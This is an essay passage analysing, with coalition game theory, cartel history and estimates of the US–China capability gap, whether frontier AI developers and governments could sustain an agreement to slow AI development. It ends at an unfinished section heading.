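The group of four produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 if everyone joined, and outsiders get 7.2 of the 8. There are 210 ways to pick four developers out of ten, and each developer would rather stay out. Suppose that, as in Selten's model, they decide simultaneously and all join with the same probability, and that an agreement with fewer than four signatories has no effect. Each would then join about 14% of the time, and at least four would sign only about 4% of the time. A stable group of four is more likely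 if some developers are known to care more than others, or if the developers can talk before deciding.

Raising the value of restraint makes the group smaller.

| Value of one developer's restraint to each developer | Members | Gain per developer if all ten joined | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.0 | 20% |

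Two developers are enough to make an agreement worthwhile if restraint is very valuable, and a third can stay out without destroying it. When the benefits of restraint barely outweigh its drawbacks, nearly everyone has to take part, but then the agreement achieves little.

Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when no outside authority can enforce a treaty, many countries sign only if full cooperation would be little better than no cooperation. Where the potential gains are large, membership tends to be small. He got similar results from two models. One works out the signatories, the terms and the outsiders' behavior together. The other is a repeated game that allows only punishments the members would not later prefer to negotiate away. In both, treaties do little when many countries share a resource.

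Nordhaus calls the tendency of stable climate coalitions to be small the "small coalition paradox". He calculates that if identical countries can choose both whether to join and how deeply to cut emissions, stable groups would have only two or three members. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. As a group grows, its best policy requires deeper cuts, which gives each member more reason to leave. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring very little of its members, as a ban on AI-designed pathogens would.

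### Rivalry makes staying out pay more

A country that stays out of a climate treaty gains mainly by avoiding the cost of cutting emissions. An AI developer that stays out of a restraint agreement can also take customers from the members. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three equal laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable.

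In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it sufficiently reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over time). Under a common rule that served all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A racing laboratory requires 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from ignoring the danger it creates for its rivals, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. A pledge by the three to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up.

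The exact split deserves little weight because it depends largely on the strength of the contest, which Gan chose so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. But the result suggests that developers could all take the danger seriously and still refuse to join because they fear losing the market.

If each outsider in the ten-developer example also takes business worth 0.15 from each member, five members would lose 0.25 each, so an agreement needs six. Those six would net 0.2 each, while the four outsiders would get 2.7 each. Rivalry raises the number of members an agreement needs and widens the advantage of staying out from 1 to 2.5.

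More competitors also make the race faster in Gan's model. With two laboratories, they put 11% of their computing power into capability research. With three, the share is 50%, and with four it is 95%, the most the model allows. If an agreement leaves several strong developers outside, its members are therefore expected to hold back when competition is fiercest.

### When only the most capable model matters

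The discussion so far assumes that each developer's restraint makes everyone a little safer. That holds if the danger adds up across developers, as in Gan's model, where a catastrophe can start at any laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the danger depends only on the most capable model. In that case, a laboratory that slows down while an equally capable rival keeps racing makes nobody safer.

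In Gan's baseline scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common pace would cut it to 6%. These figures are inputs and outputs of an illustrative scenario, and 75% is the upper end of the range Gan considers. The table shows what happens if only some of the three hold to the common pace and the rest keep racing as before.

| Laboratories at the common pace | Risk if danger adds up | Risk if only the most capable model matters |
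|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 61% | 75% |
| 2 | 39% | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |

The middle column slightly understates one laboratory's influence in Gan's model, where if one laboratory holds back sharply, its rivals slow part of the way. The last column matches Anthropic's view that one laboratory's pause mostly changes who leads. *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper on the control of frontier companies, warns that the laboratory that pauses could also lose years of work.

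The stable size of an agreement also changes when one developer racing at the frontier is enough to prevent a slowdown. In the ten-developer example, suppose all ten are at the frontier and a slowdown is worth 3 to each. If only nine join, they achieve nothing and each loses 1. If all ten join, each nets 2. A member that left would restart the race and get 0, so it stays. Full membership is therefore stable, whereas in the earlier case the group stopped at four. But the agreement now needs every developer, so one that doubts the danger, or values winning at more than 2, can stop it.

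If three developers are at the frontier and seven are far behind, an agreement among the three leaders is enough. Each leader gets a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2, and the other seven get 3 each without signing anything. Such an agreement lasts only until an outsider catches up. If that happened a third of the way through the agreed period and the members still kept to their limits to the end, the benefit would fall from 3 to 1, which would only just cover their costs.

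The number of developers at or near the frontier then matters much more than the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that a halt must cover every country to be effective, but predicts that a coalition led by the United States and China would either draw in nearly all the others or hold back their AI development enough that it poses no threat.

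Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The view that the most capable model sets the level of risk fits loss of control over an unusually capable system. It fits misuse less well, because a weaker model with poor safeguards can also help an attacker, so each careless developer adds to the danger. If both risks are real, an agreement among the leading developers would reduce the risk of losing control but leave much of the risk of misuse.

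### Waiting for enough members

An entry-into-force threshold can change who joins. Suppose each developer's restraint is again worth 0.3 to every developer, but the agreement binds nobody until all ten have signed. A developer that refuses gets 0, because there is no agreement to free ride on. One that signs gets 2.0 if everyone else signs and 0 if they don't, so signing is never worse than refusing.

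But this gives every developer a veto. If nine have signed and one refuses, the nine could net 1.7 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A holdout that expects this will refuse and get 2.7. The threshold works only if the members would prefer no agreement to one with nine members, and with these payoffs they would prefer the nine-member agreement.

With a threshold of eight, no single developer can block the agreement by refusing to join. Each of the eight members would net 1.4 and each of the two outsiders would get 2.4, so a ninth developer has no reason to sign. The threshold in effect sets the number of members, and the developers are back to competing to be one of the two outsiders.

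*The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, a 2020 paper on agreements about AI ethics, considers an agreement that succeeds only if a large enough share of developers contributes. Otherwise, everyone risks losing part of what they have. The paper compares this threshold to the ratification thresholds in treaties. Labor and shipping treaties also have them.

### Making it costly to stay out

In the ten-developer example, a developer gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 by joining an agreement that would go ahead anyway, so it is 0.7 better off staying out. A penalty above 0.7 on outsiders makes joining the better choice for every developer.

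Members are more likely to impose penalties individually, for instance by each closing its own market, so the total penalty on each outsider grows with membership. Suppose each member reduces every outsider's payoff by 0.12 without losing anything itself. With four members, an outsider gets 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72 and would net only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. With seven members, an outsider gets 2.1 − 0.84 = 1.26 and would net 1.4 by joining. From seven members on, no member gains by leaving and every outsider gains by joining, so membership grows until all ten developers have joined and nobody faces a penalty.

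A threshold of seven would carry the group past this tipping point.

| Terms | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Threshold of eight | 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Threshold of ten | 10, or none if one refuses | 2.0 | no outsiders |
| Threshold of seven, with penalties | 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders |

Under the last set of terms, signing is never worse than refusing, whatever the others do, and no single developer has a veto.

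The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined the two devices. It could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Article 4 of the original text also restricted trade with outsiders. It required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's taking effect. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as appliances, and ban imports of those from non-parties. Later amendments banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties from 1993 and extended the bans to more substances.

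A country that met the limits without joining could be exempt from the penalty if it supplied data showing that it complied and a meeting of the parties agreed. The penalty therefore applied to countries that would not restrain themselves, rather than to all countries that had not joined.

Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade measures were only part of the reason, because industry was developing substitutes for the restricted chemicals, which made restraint much cheaper than it would be for AI developers today. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty also has to enforce both participation and compliance, but cautions that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy.

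Nordhaus tested the idea for climate policy. Members of his proposed club commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff earns money for the countries that impose it, so they have a reason to follow through, whereas developers that carried out a threat to resume racing would put themselves in more danger.

His simulation divides the world into 15 regions and tries 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joins at any carbon price. When he started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty without tariff penalties, the group always fell apart. In one example with a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, joining a club of high-income countries would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would be worth $44.1 billion a year with a 4% tariff on outsiders.

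The tariff needed depends on how much the club asks of its members.

| Carbon price per ton | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff |

At a target carbon price of $100, joining is so expensive that most regions would rather pay the tariff. Because few members impose the tariff, it also costs outsiders less. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. A demanding agreement can therefore achieve less than a moderate one.

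These results depend on favorable assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that countries have amended trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders don't retaliate, and he warns that the proposal could endanger the open trading system. His model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, where damage jumps suddenly, though such a danger is closer to what many people fear from AI. He notes that if damage became unlimited beyond some level of emissions, a group might hold together after one country left, but not if several countries came and went.

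Several proposals for AI treaties already use trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one that would make access to trade conditional on meeting AI standards. It compares this to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market. The rationale is that treaties have tended to work better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement.

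The $100 case is the worrying one for AI. The threat of losing a large market might be enough to get most developers to join a ban on a few dangerous uses. But a long slowdown could make a developer lose its place at the frontier, and one that expected to win the race might accept almost any tariff rather than join. The penalty also works only to the extent that an outsider needs to trade with the members. Companies cannot impose tariffs, so a group of developers would need governments to do it.

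## How outsiders erode an agreement

Some developers will stay outside an agreement whatever the penalty, and the members' restraint gives these outsiders a reason to grow. In a cartel, for example, outsiders can sell at the cartel's high price without limiting their own sales, so they expand, and new firms enter the market. The members must then cut their sales further to keep the price up, or let it fall. Either way they earn less, so they have less to lose by quitting or cheating. Once enough members do so, the price falls back to its level before the cartel.

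Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs any producer 20 to make. Competition would push the price down to 20. A cartel with no outsiders would earn the most by charging 60 and selling 40 units. The table shows how the cartel's best price and each side's earnings change as outsiders sell more.

| Outsiders sell | Cartel's best price | Members sell | Members earn | Outsiders earn |
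|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 900 | 600 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 800 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When outsiders sell 40 units, they earn twice as much as the members, although the members keep the price up. A small outsider gains by expanding as long as the price exceeds its costs. Unless something stops the outsiders, they expand until the cartel has no effect, as in the last row.

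If members expect outsiders to erode their profits, they may start cheating, and the agreement can collapse while the outsiders are still small. Like the chance of a knockout innovation, shrinking profits weaken the threat of a price war because they leave members with less future profit to lose. If outsiders take 25% of the members' remaining joint profit in every period, even the most patient four-firm cartel cannot deter cheating.

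How quickly outsiders erode an agreement depends on entry barriers, which make it slow or expensive for them to start up or expand. Examples are long construction times, patents, and shortages of skilled workers.

### Citric acid and oil

Citric acid gives soft drinks and many foods their sour taste. In March 1991 four large producers, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), Haarmann & Reimer, Hoffmann-La Roche and Jungbunzlauer, began fixing its price and their market shares. A fifth producer joined in May 1992. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002), they also ended discounts for all but the five largest customers and set up a system to monitor one another.

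Cargill, a large American producer outside the citric acid cartel, did it little harm. Its plant was already close to its best level of use, so it had little room to take on new customers. An outsider in that position gains more from a high price than from undercutting it, and Cargill itself led increases in list prices in February and August 1991, according to *Economic Impacts of the Citric Acid Cartel*.

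New producers were a bigger threat. Scores of Chinese companies started making citric acid in the early 1990s (Milmo 2008, *Chinese citric acid producers face up to dumping charges*). The cartel responded with a joint campaign to undercut them and win back customers, which meant giving up part of the high price it existed to protect.

American investigators, not Chinese competition, ended the citric acid cartel after about four years. *What Can We Learn from the ADM Global Price Conspiracies?* (Connor, 1998) estimated that ADM's two price-fixing conspiracies, including the one in citric acid, cost American buyers $116 million to $378 million in overcharges.

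The Chinese producers kept growing after the cartel's high prices ended. In 2008 three American producers, including ADM and Cargill, asked their government for import duties of more than 350%. Akin Gump's *Citric Acid Producers File Antidumping Petition Against China* reported their complaint that Chinese exports to the United States had tripled since 1996 while Chinese prices fell. High cartel prices probably brought some Chinese producers into the market sooner. But their growth continued for more than a decade without a cartel, which suggests that low costs mattered more.

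Oil is a longer-running case. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets output targets for its member governments. High prices in the 1970s drew in oil from outside OPEC, including the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, and OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in the early 1970s to less than a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts, reducing its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to about 3.4 million in 1985, when it abandoned the cuts to win back customers. The oil price roughly halved in 1986.

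American shale companies could respond much faster than those earlier outsiders. A large offshore field can take most of a decade to develop, but a shale well can produce oil within months. US crude output grew from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 9.4 million in 2015, helped by several years of prices around $100 a barrel. In November 2014 OPEC refused to cut its output to support the price, which fell from about $115 in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Many shale companies went bankrupt, but US output fell by only about 0.6 million barrels a day in 2016. The low price also badly hurt the governments of OPEC's members.

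In late 2016 OPEC's members agreed to cut about 1.2 million barrels a day, and eleven other countries, led by Russia, agreed to cut almost 0.6 million more. The average oil price rose from about $44 in 2016 to $71 in 2018. The American companies had made no commitment to cut, and over the same two years their output rose by about 2.1 million barrels a day, more than OPEC and its partners had together agreed to cut.

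By 2024 the United States was producing about 13.2 million barrels of crude a day. Qatar had left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola, after a dispute over its quota, at the start of 2024. That left twelve members with roughly a third of the world's crude output. The enlarged group, OPEC+, has raised prices for its members, but the higher prices have also benefited producers in the United States, its largest outside competitor.

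Russia could join the agreement to limit oil output because its government could commit Russian oil companies to it. Nobody could commit the American companies, because they were hundreds of private businesses and antitrust law forbids them to agree on output. China looks more like Russia in this respect, because its government can impose limits on its AI developers.

### How long a lead lasts

Outsiders erode a restraint agreement by catching up with its members in capability. As the members' lead shrinks, customers have less reason to stay with them, and each member loses more by continuing to hold back.

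Suppose the members lead by T months, so that outsiders working at full speed need T months to get to where the members are now. The members slow to a fraction s of full speed. After t months, the outsiders have made t months' worth of progress and the members s × t. The lead has shrunk by (1 − s) × t, and it is gone when

t = T/(1 − s).

| Members' speed | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6.5-month lead lasts |
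|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pause) | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| One quarter | 4 months | 8.7 months |
| One half | 6 months | 13 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 26 months |

Members with a lead of T months can delay their own progress by T months before outsiders catch up, whether they pause or only slow down. At half speed, a 3-month lead runs out after 6 months, in which the members make 3 months' worth of progress instead of 6. At three-quarters speed, it runs out after 12 months, in which they make 9 months' worth. The delay is 3 months in both cases. A pause gives safety researchers all of the extra time at once, to study the models that already exist. A slowdown spreads it out, so they can study newer models as they appear, which may be more useful.

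The best public evidence on the size of the lead comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. The strongest of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight score on a general index of capability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is published, so the lead looks shortest just after a release.

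The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. They cautioned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for an earlier set of models.

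| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General capability, on average | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may be more accurate. None of these figures measures Chinese capability as a whole, because companies such as Alibaba sell access to some of their models without publishing them.

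If the leading American developers agreed to work at half speed, a lead of three to seven months would last between six and fourteen months before outsiders caught up. This estimate depends on assumptions that are probably wrong, some of which make it too long and others too short.

Some outsiders learn from members' products, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These outsiders can slow down when the members do. If members slow to a fraction s of full speed, and a fraction d of the outsiders' progress depends on the members' progress, a lead of T months lasts T/[(1 − s)(1 − d)] months. At half speed, a 3-month lead lasts 6 months if the outsiders' progress doesn't depend on the members' at all, and 12 months if d is one half. If d is 1, the outsiders never catch up.

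Nobody knows the real value of d. The essay *America First* uses rough estimates by the researcher Gavin Leech to suggest that pacing American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but it describes this as speculation. Some evidence from the autumn points the other way. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, noted that Chinese developers had released no flagship model for more than two months, just as American companies and security agencies were stepping up their measures against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out and ranked fourth in the world on one general index, after many people had taken the silence as proof that Chinese developers could not advance without copying. One model cannot settle the matter, since Moonshot may have gathered much of its training data before the defenses tightened, but it makes a value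 of d close to 1 hard to believe.

The public record also omits unreleased models. Raschka points out that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so what matters is how much longer American companies hold theirs back. If they wait two months longer, a measured lead of 3 months is really 5, and would last 10 months if the American companies slowed to half speed. An agreement that delayed releases would widen the gap between public and actual progress. Outsiders would seem to be catching up on public rankings even if members were keeping their lead. Members might then abandon a working agreement for fear of a rival that was still well behind.

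Finally, outsiders could move faster than today's full speed if they use AI to speed up their own research while members refrain. At one and a half times that speed, they would close a 3-month gap with members at half speed in 3 months, instead of the 6 it would take at full speed. An agreement that limits the use of AI to build AI could therefore be especially short-lived.

The nearest outsider could be American rather than Chinese. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stayed out of an agreement could overtake the others in weeks. In a joint interview, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says of the September statements that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer defects.

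### The China argument

Amodei limits any slowdown to the length of the lead over China because he thinks it would be a "grave danger" if Chinese projects overtook American ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that the Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. He adds that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

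The arithmetic supports Amodei's limit, but it also shows that a slowdown can shrink America's lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. If Chinese developers keep their speed, however, each month of delay shortens it by a month. His claim holds only if they slow down too, or if keeping the lead just means not falling behind.

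Berkowitz reported that David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley who oppose any slowdown answered the September statements by saying that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful argument about timing in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that every month of lead matters for safety, because two closely matched rivals would abandon caution during the most dangerous period. On this view, members should save their lead for that period. Amodei would presumably reply that the period has begun, since AI already speeds up AI development. The disagreement is partly about when safety work is most productive, and the evidence on that is limited.

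Bauschard objects from the other side, though he agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. He questions what the lead consists of, since China could be behind on a mathematics test but ahead in robots or factories, and a country with a better model still has to build its drones. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other, holds up outside benchmarks, and survives the next release. This is a fair criticism of treating a 93-day gap as a measure of military danger. It is less reassuring about the danger of losing control of AI, which doesn't depend on a country's factories in the same way.

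Bauschard also finds Amodei's argument inconsistent. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, yet assumes that China could control it and use it as a weapon. These fears are compatible, since Amodei presents them as alternatives, but they call for different policies. If the main danger is loss of control, it also threatens China, which then has its own reason to slow down. A race could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

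Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that ordinary safety rules would cost too little to matter in the race, perhaps 1% or 2% against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If a 2% cost means working at 98% of full speed, a 3-month lead would last 150 months. This is a strong reply to people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing requirements. The argument doesn't cover slowing to half speed, and the essay notes that most advocates of a pause want China to pause too.

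It is uncertain whether China would agree. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering". Singer thinks this position reflects the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The way Amodei wrote about China may have made agreement harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that nobody should call a country a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though the study did not cover the leaders who would decide.

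### Slowing outsiders down or bringing them in

Members can respond to outsiders by denying them chips, protecting their own models from theft, or persuading them to join, and these measures affect the length of members' lead differently. If members start with a lead of T months and work at a fraction s of full speed while outsiders work at a fraction v, the lead lasts T/(v − s) months. It never runs out if v is no greater than s. The table assumes a 3-month lead and members at half speed. Its figures for export controls and for a Chinese agreement are illustrative.

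| Situation | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| No measures | 6 months |
| Export controls hold outsiders to three-quarters speed | 12 months |
| An outsider steals the members' best model | 0 months |
| China joins, and the next outsider is two years behind | 48 months |

**Chip export controls** target the outsiders' main weakness. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply 4% as much computing capacity as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

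America's large advantage in chips has produced a lead of only a few months over China. Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese use of data centers abroad, and distillation, in which Chinese developers train their own models on outputs collected from American ones through thousands of fake accounts. If that is right, tighter enforcement could lengthen the lead. Following a leader may also take far less computing power than leading, in which case chip controls will always produce a smaller lead than the chip advantage suggests.

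Controls are also hard for a government to maintain. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an advanced but no longer top-of-the-line chip (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them. Chipmakers have a strong incentive to lobby for such sales. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, while the US government buys very little from them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise: the United States would let the quality of exported chips rise only as fast as China's own chips improve, keeping the US relative advantage fixed. A fixed advantage would at least let members of a restraint agreement predict how long their lead would last.

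**Security** matters because a stolen model ends the members' lead at once, however fast they are moving. An agreement may also make theft more attractive by leaving members with powerful models they haven't released. Aschenbrenner warned in his essay that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories greatly improved their security.

Distillation is harder to stop than theft because members sell the outputs that outsiders copy. Stopping it would slow outsiders only once, since they would then rely on their own research, which doesn't slow down when members do. Security therefore helps protect the members' lead but doesn't make outsiders more willing to hold back, and members would need it even without an agreement.

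**Bringing outsiders in**, as OPEC did in 2016, is the only one of these measures that adds much more than a few months. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. Its November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

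The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Outside monitored buildings, it forbids anyone to gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. These limits are far stricter than pacing and would stop every leading developer.

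MIRI expects that some countries would stay out at first, and that they could do damage even without building a dangerous system. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Companies in member countries could move forbidden research there, and even a few experts who moved could bring much knowledge with them. AI companies outside the treaty could undercut those bound by it, which would then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. As in a cartel, the members' restraint would make it more profitable to stay outside.

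The plan offers outsiders access to the members' computing power and help with the cost of monitoring. Those that refuse would lose access to chips and to the members' markets for AI services. If an outsider moved toward superintelligence, the members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that left the agreement would have twelve months to help neutralize its large chip clusters, and would face the same measures afterwards.

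The plan depends on a supply chain that only a few companies can operate. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close partners joined, no outsider could produce competitive chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would wear out. This barrier to entry is much higher than any that protected the citric acid producers or OPEC, but it may not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. MIRI therefore expects a ban to become harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

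The obvious weakness is that China has to want to join. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. Washington must then be willing to relax export controls, because Beijing has no reason to sign if they are used to preserve the American lead for good. The MIRI draft would openly give up that lead in exchange for Chinese restraint. Each government would then depend on seeing what the other was doing with its chips, so the draft leaves both free to gather their own intelligence as well as to inspect.

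## How members find out whether others comply

A threat to punish cheating does little to deter a member that expects nobody to notice. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler assumed that firms want to collude and treated detecting cheating as the central problem of cartels. A firm that cuts its price openly gains little, because its rivals match the cut at once, so it offers secret discounts instead. The others see only that they have lost customers, and must judge whether the loss is larger than chance would explain.

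Stigler thought a seller could hardly hide a discount from its rivals if it offered the discount to many small buyers, so he expected secret price cuts to go to a few large buyers. He considered collusion safest when buyers reveal every offer. Governments do this when they open sealed bids in public, which helps keep officials honest but also lets each cartel member see exactly what the others bid.

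The release of an AI model is as visible as a public bid, since competitors can test the model within hours. Training is harder to detect than a secret discount. Lost sales can reveal a discount to rivals, but a developer that trains a stronger model takes no customers from them until it sells access.

### How long cheating can go unnoticed

The detection lag is the time between a defection and the moment other members learn of it. The cartel condition given earlier, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, assumes that a cheater profits for one period before the others respond. Suppose it profits for T periods instead. It then earns

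π(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = π(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ),

while a loyal member still earns π/(n(1 − δ)). Loyalty pays at least as well if

δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Four firms need δ^T to be at least 0.75. If their discount factor δ is 0.9, they can tolerate a lag of two periods (0.9² = 0.81) but not three (0.9³ = 0.729). The table gives the longest tolerable lag for other cases.

| Members | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.95 |
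|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 periods | 13 periods |
| 3 | 3 periods | 7 periods |
| 4 | 2 periods | 5 periods |
| 10 | 1 period | 2 periods |

A group can therefore make up for having more members, or less patient ones, by checking on each other faster.

Checks can deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it. Suppose the others have a fixed chance q of catching a cheater in each period. Complying is then at least as profitable as cheating if q is at least (n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ, which is one third for four firms (n = 4) with a discount factor δ of 0.9. At that rate a cheater profits for three periods on average, whereas a fixed detection delay can last at most two periods before cheating becomes more profitable. Unpredictable checks allow a longer average delay because the cheater might lose all later profits after the first period, and earlier losses count for more.

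### False alarms

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) drops the earlier assumption that members learn for certain when somebody has cheated. In its model, firms agree to limit output but see only the market price, which also moves with demand. A low price could mean that a member has overproduced or that buyers want less. The firms keep to their limits while the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below, they all produce more for a fixed time, which amounts to a price war, and then return to the agreement.

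Price wars happen in this equilibrium even though no firm cheats and every firm knows that. They happen because if the firms excused a low price whenever they believed demand was weak, any of them could overproduce and blame the low price on demand.

The economist Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook has a simpler version that shows how much this can cost. Two firms share a market. In each period there is some chance of a slump in which nobody buys. A firm that sells nothing can't tell a slump from a rival's secret price cut, so a price war follows either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model gives these results:

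| Chance of a slump per period | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Time spent in price wars | Value lost to price wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% | 15% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 29% | 25% |
| 30% | 4 periods | 55% | 48% |
| 45% | None is long enough | – | – |

Poor information makes the agreement expensive at first and then impossible, although both firms would have kept to it.

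Porter tested the idea on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly in the 1880s, before the United States had an antitrust law. The committee gave each railroad a share of the traffic and published weekly figures on what each had carried. A railroad's share could fall because a rival had cut its rates secretly or because shippers happened to choose another line.

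In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and found that demand and costs alone could not explain the movement of prices. The railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars, and in cooperative weeks prices were about 66% higher and shipments about a third lower. Glenn Ellison reanalyzed the same records in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), allowing for demand that stays high or low for weeks at a time. He also found price wars, and some evidence that they followed the sort of signal Green and Porter had in mind, such as an unusual division of the traffic. He found little support for a competing theory that cartels are most fragile during booms.

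This is good evidence that cartels can break down and recover repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that nobody cheated, since a railroad that secretly cut its rates would have left much the same evidence as one that gained traffic by chance. Weekly reporting did not prevent the price wars, so frequent reports are not enough if members can't tell what they mean.

A false alarm would do more damage in an AI agreement than among the railroads, which could restore their old rates after a price war. Developers that raced for three months over a misunderstanding could stop again, but they would keep the capabilities they had built. They therefore have good reason to investigate before responding, though investigating gives a real cheater more time to pull ahead.

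### Hidden models

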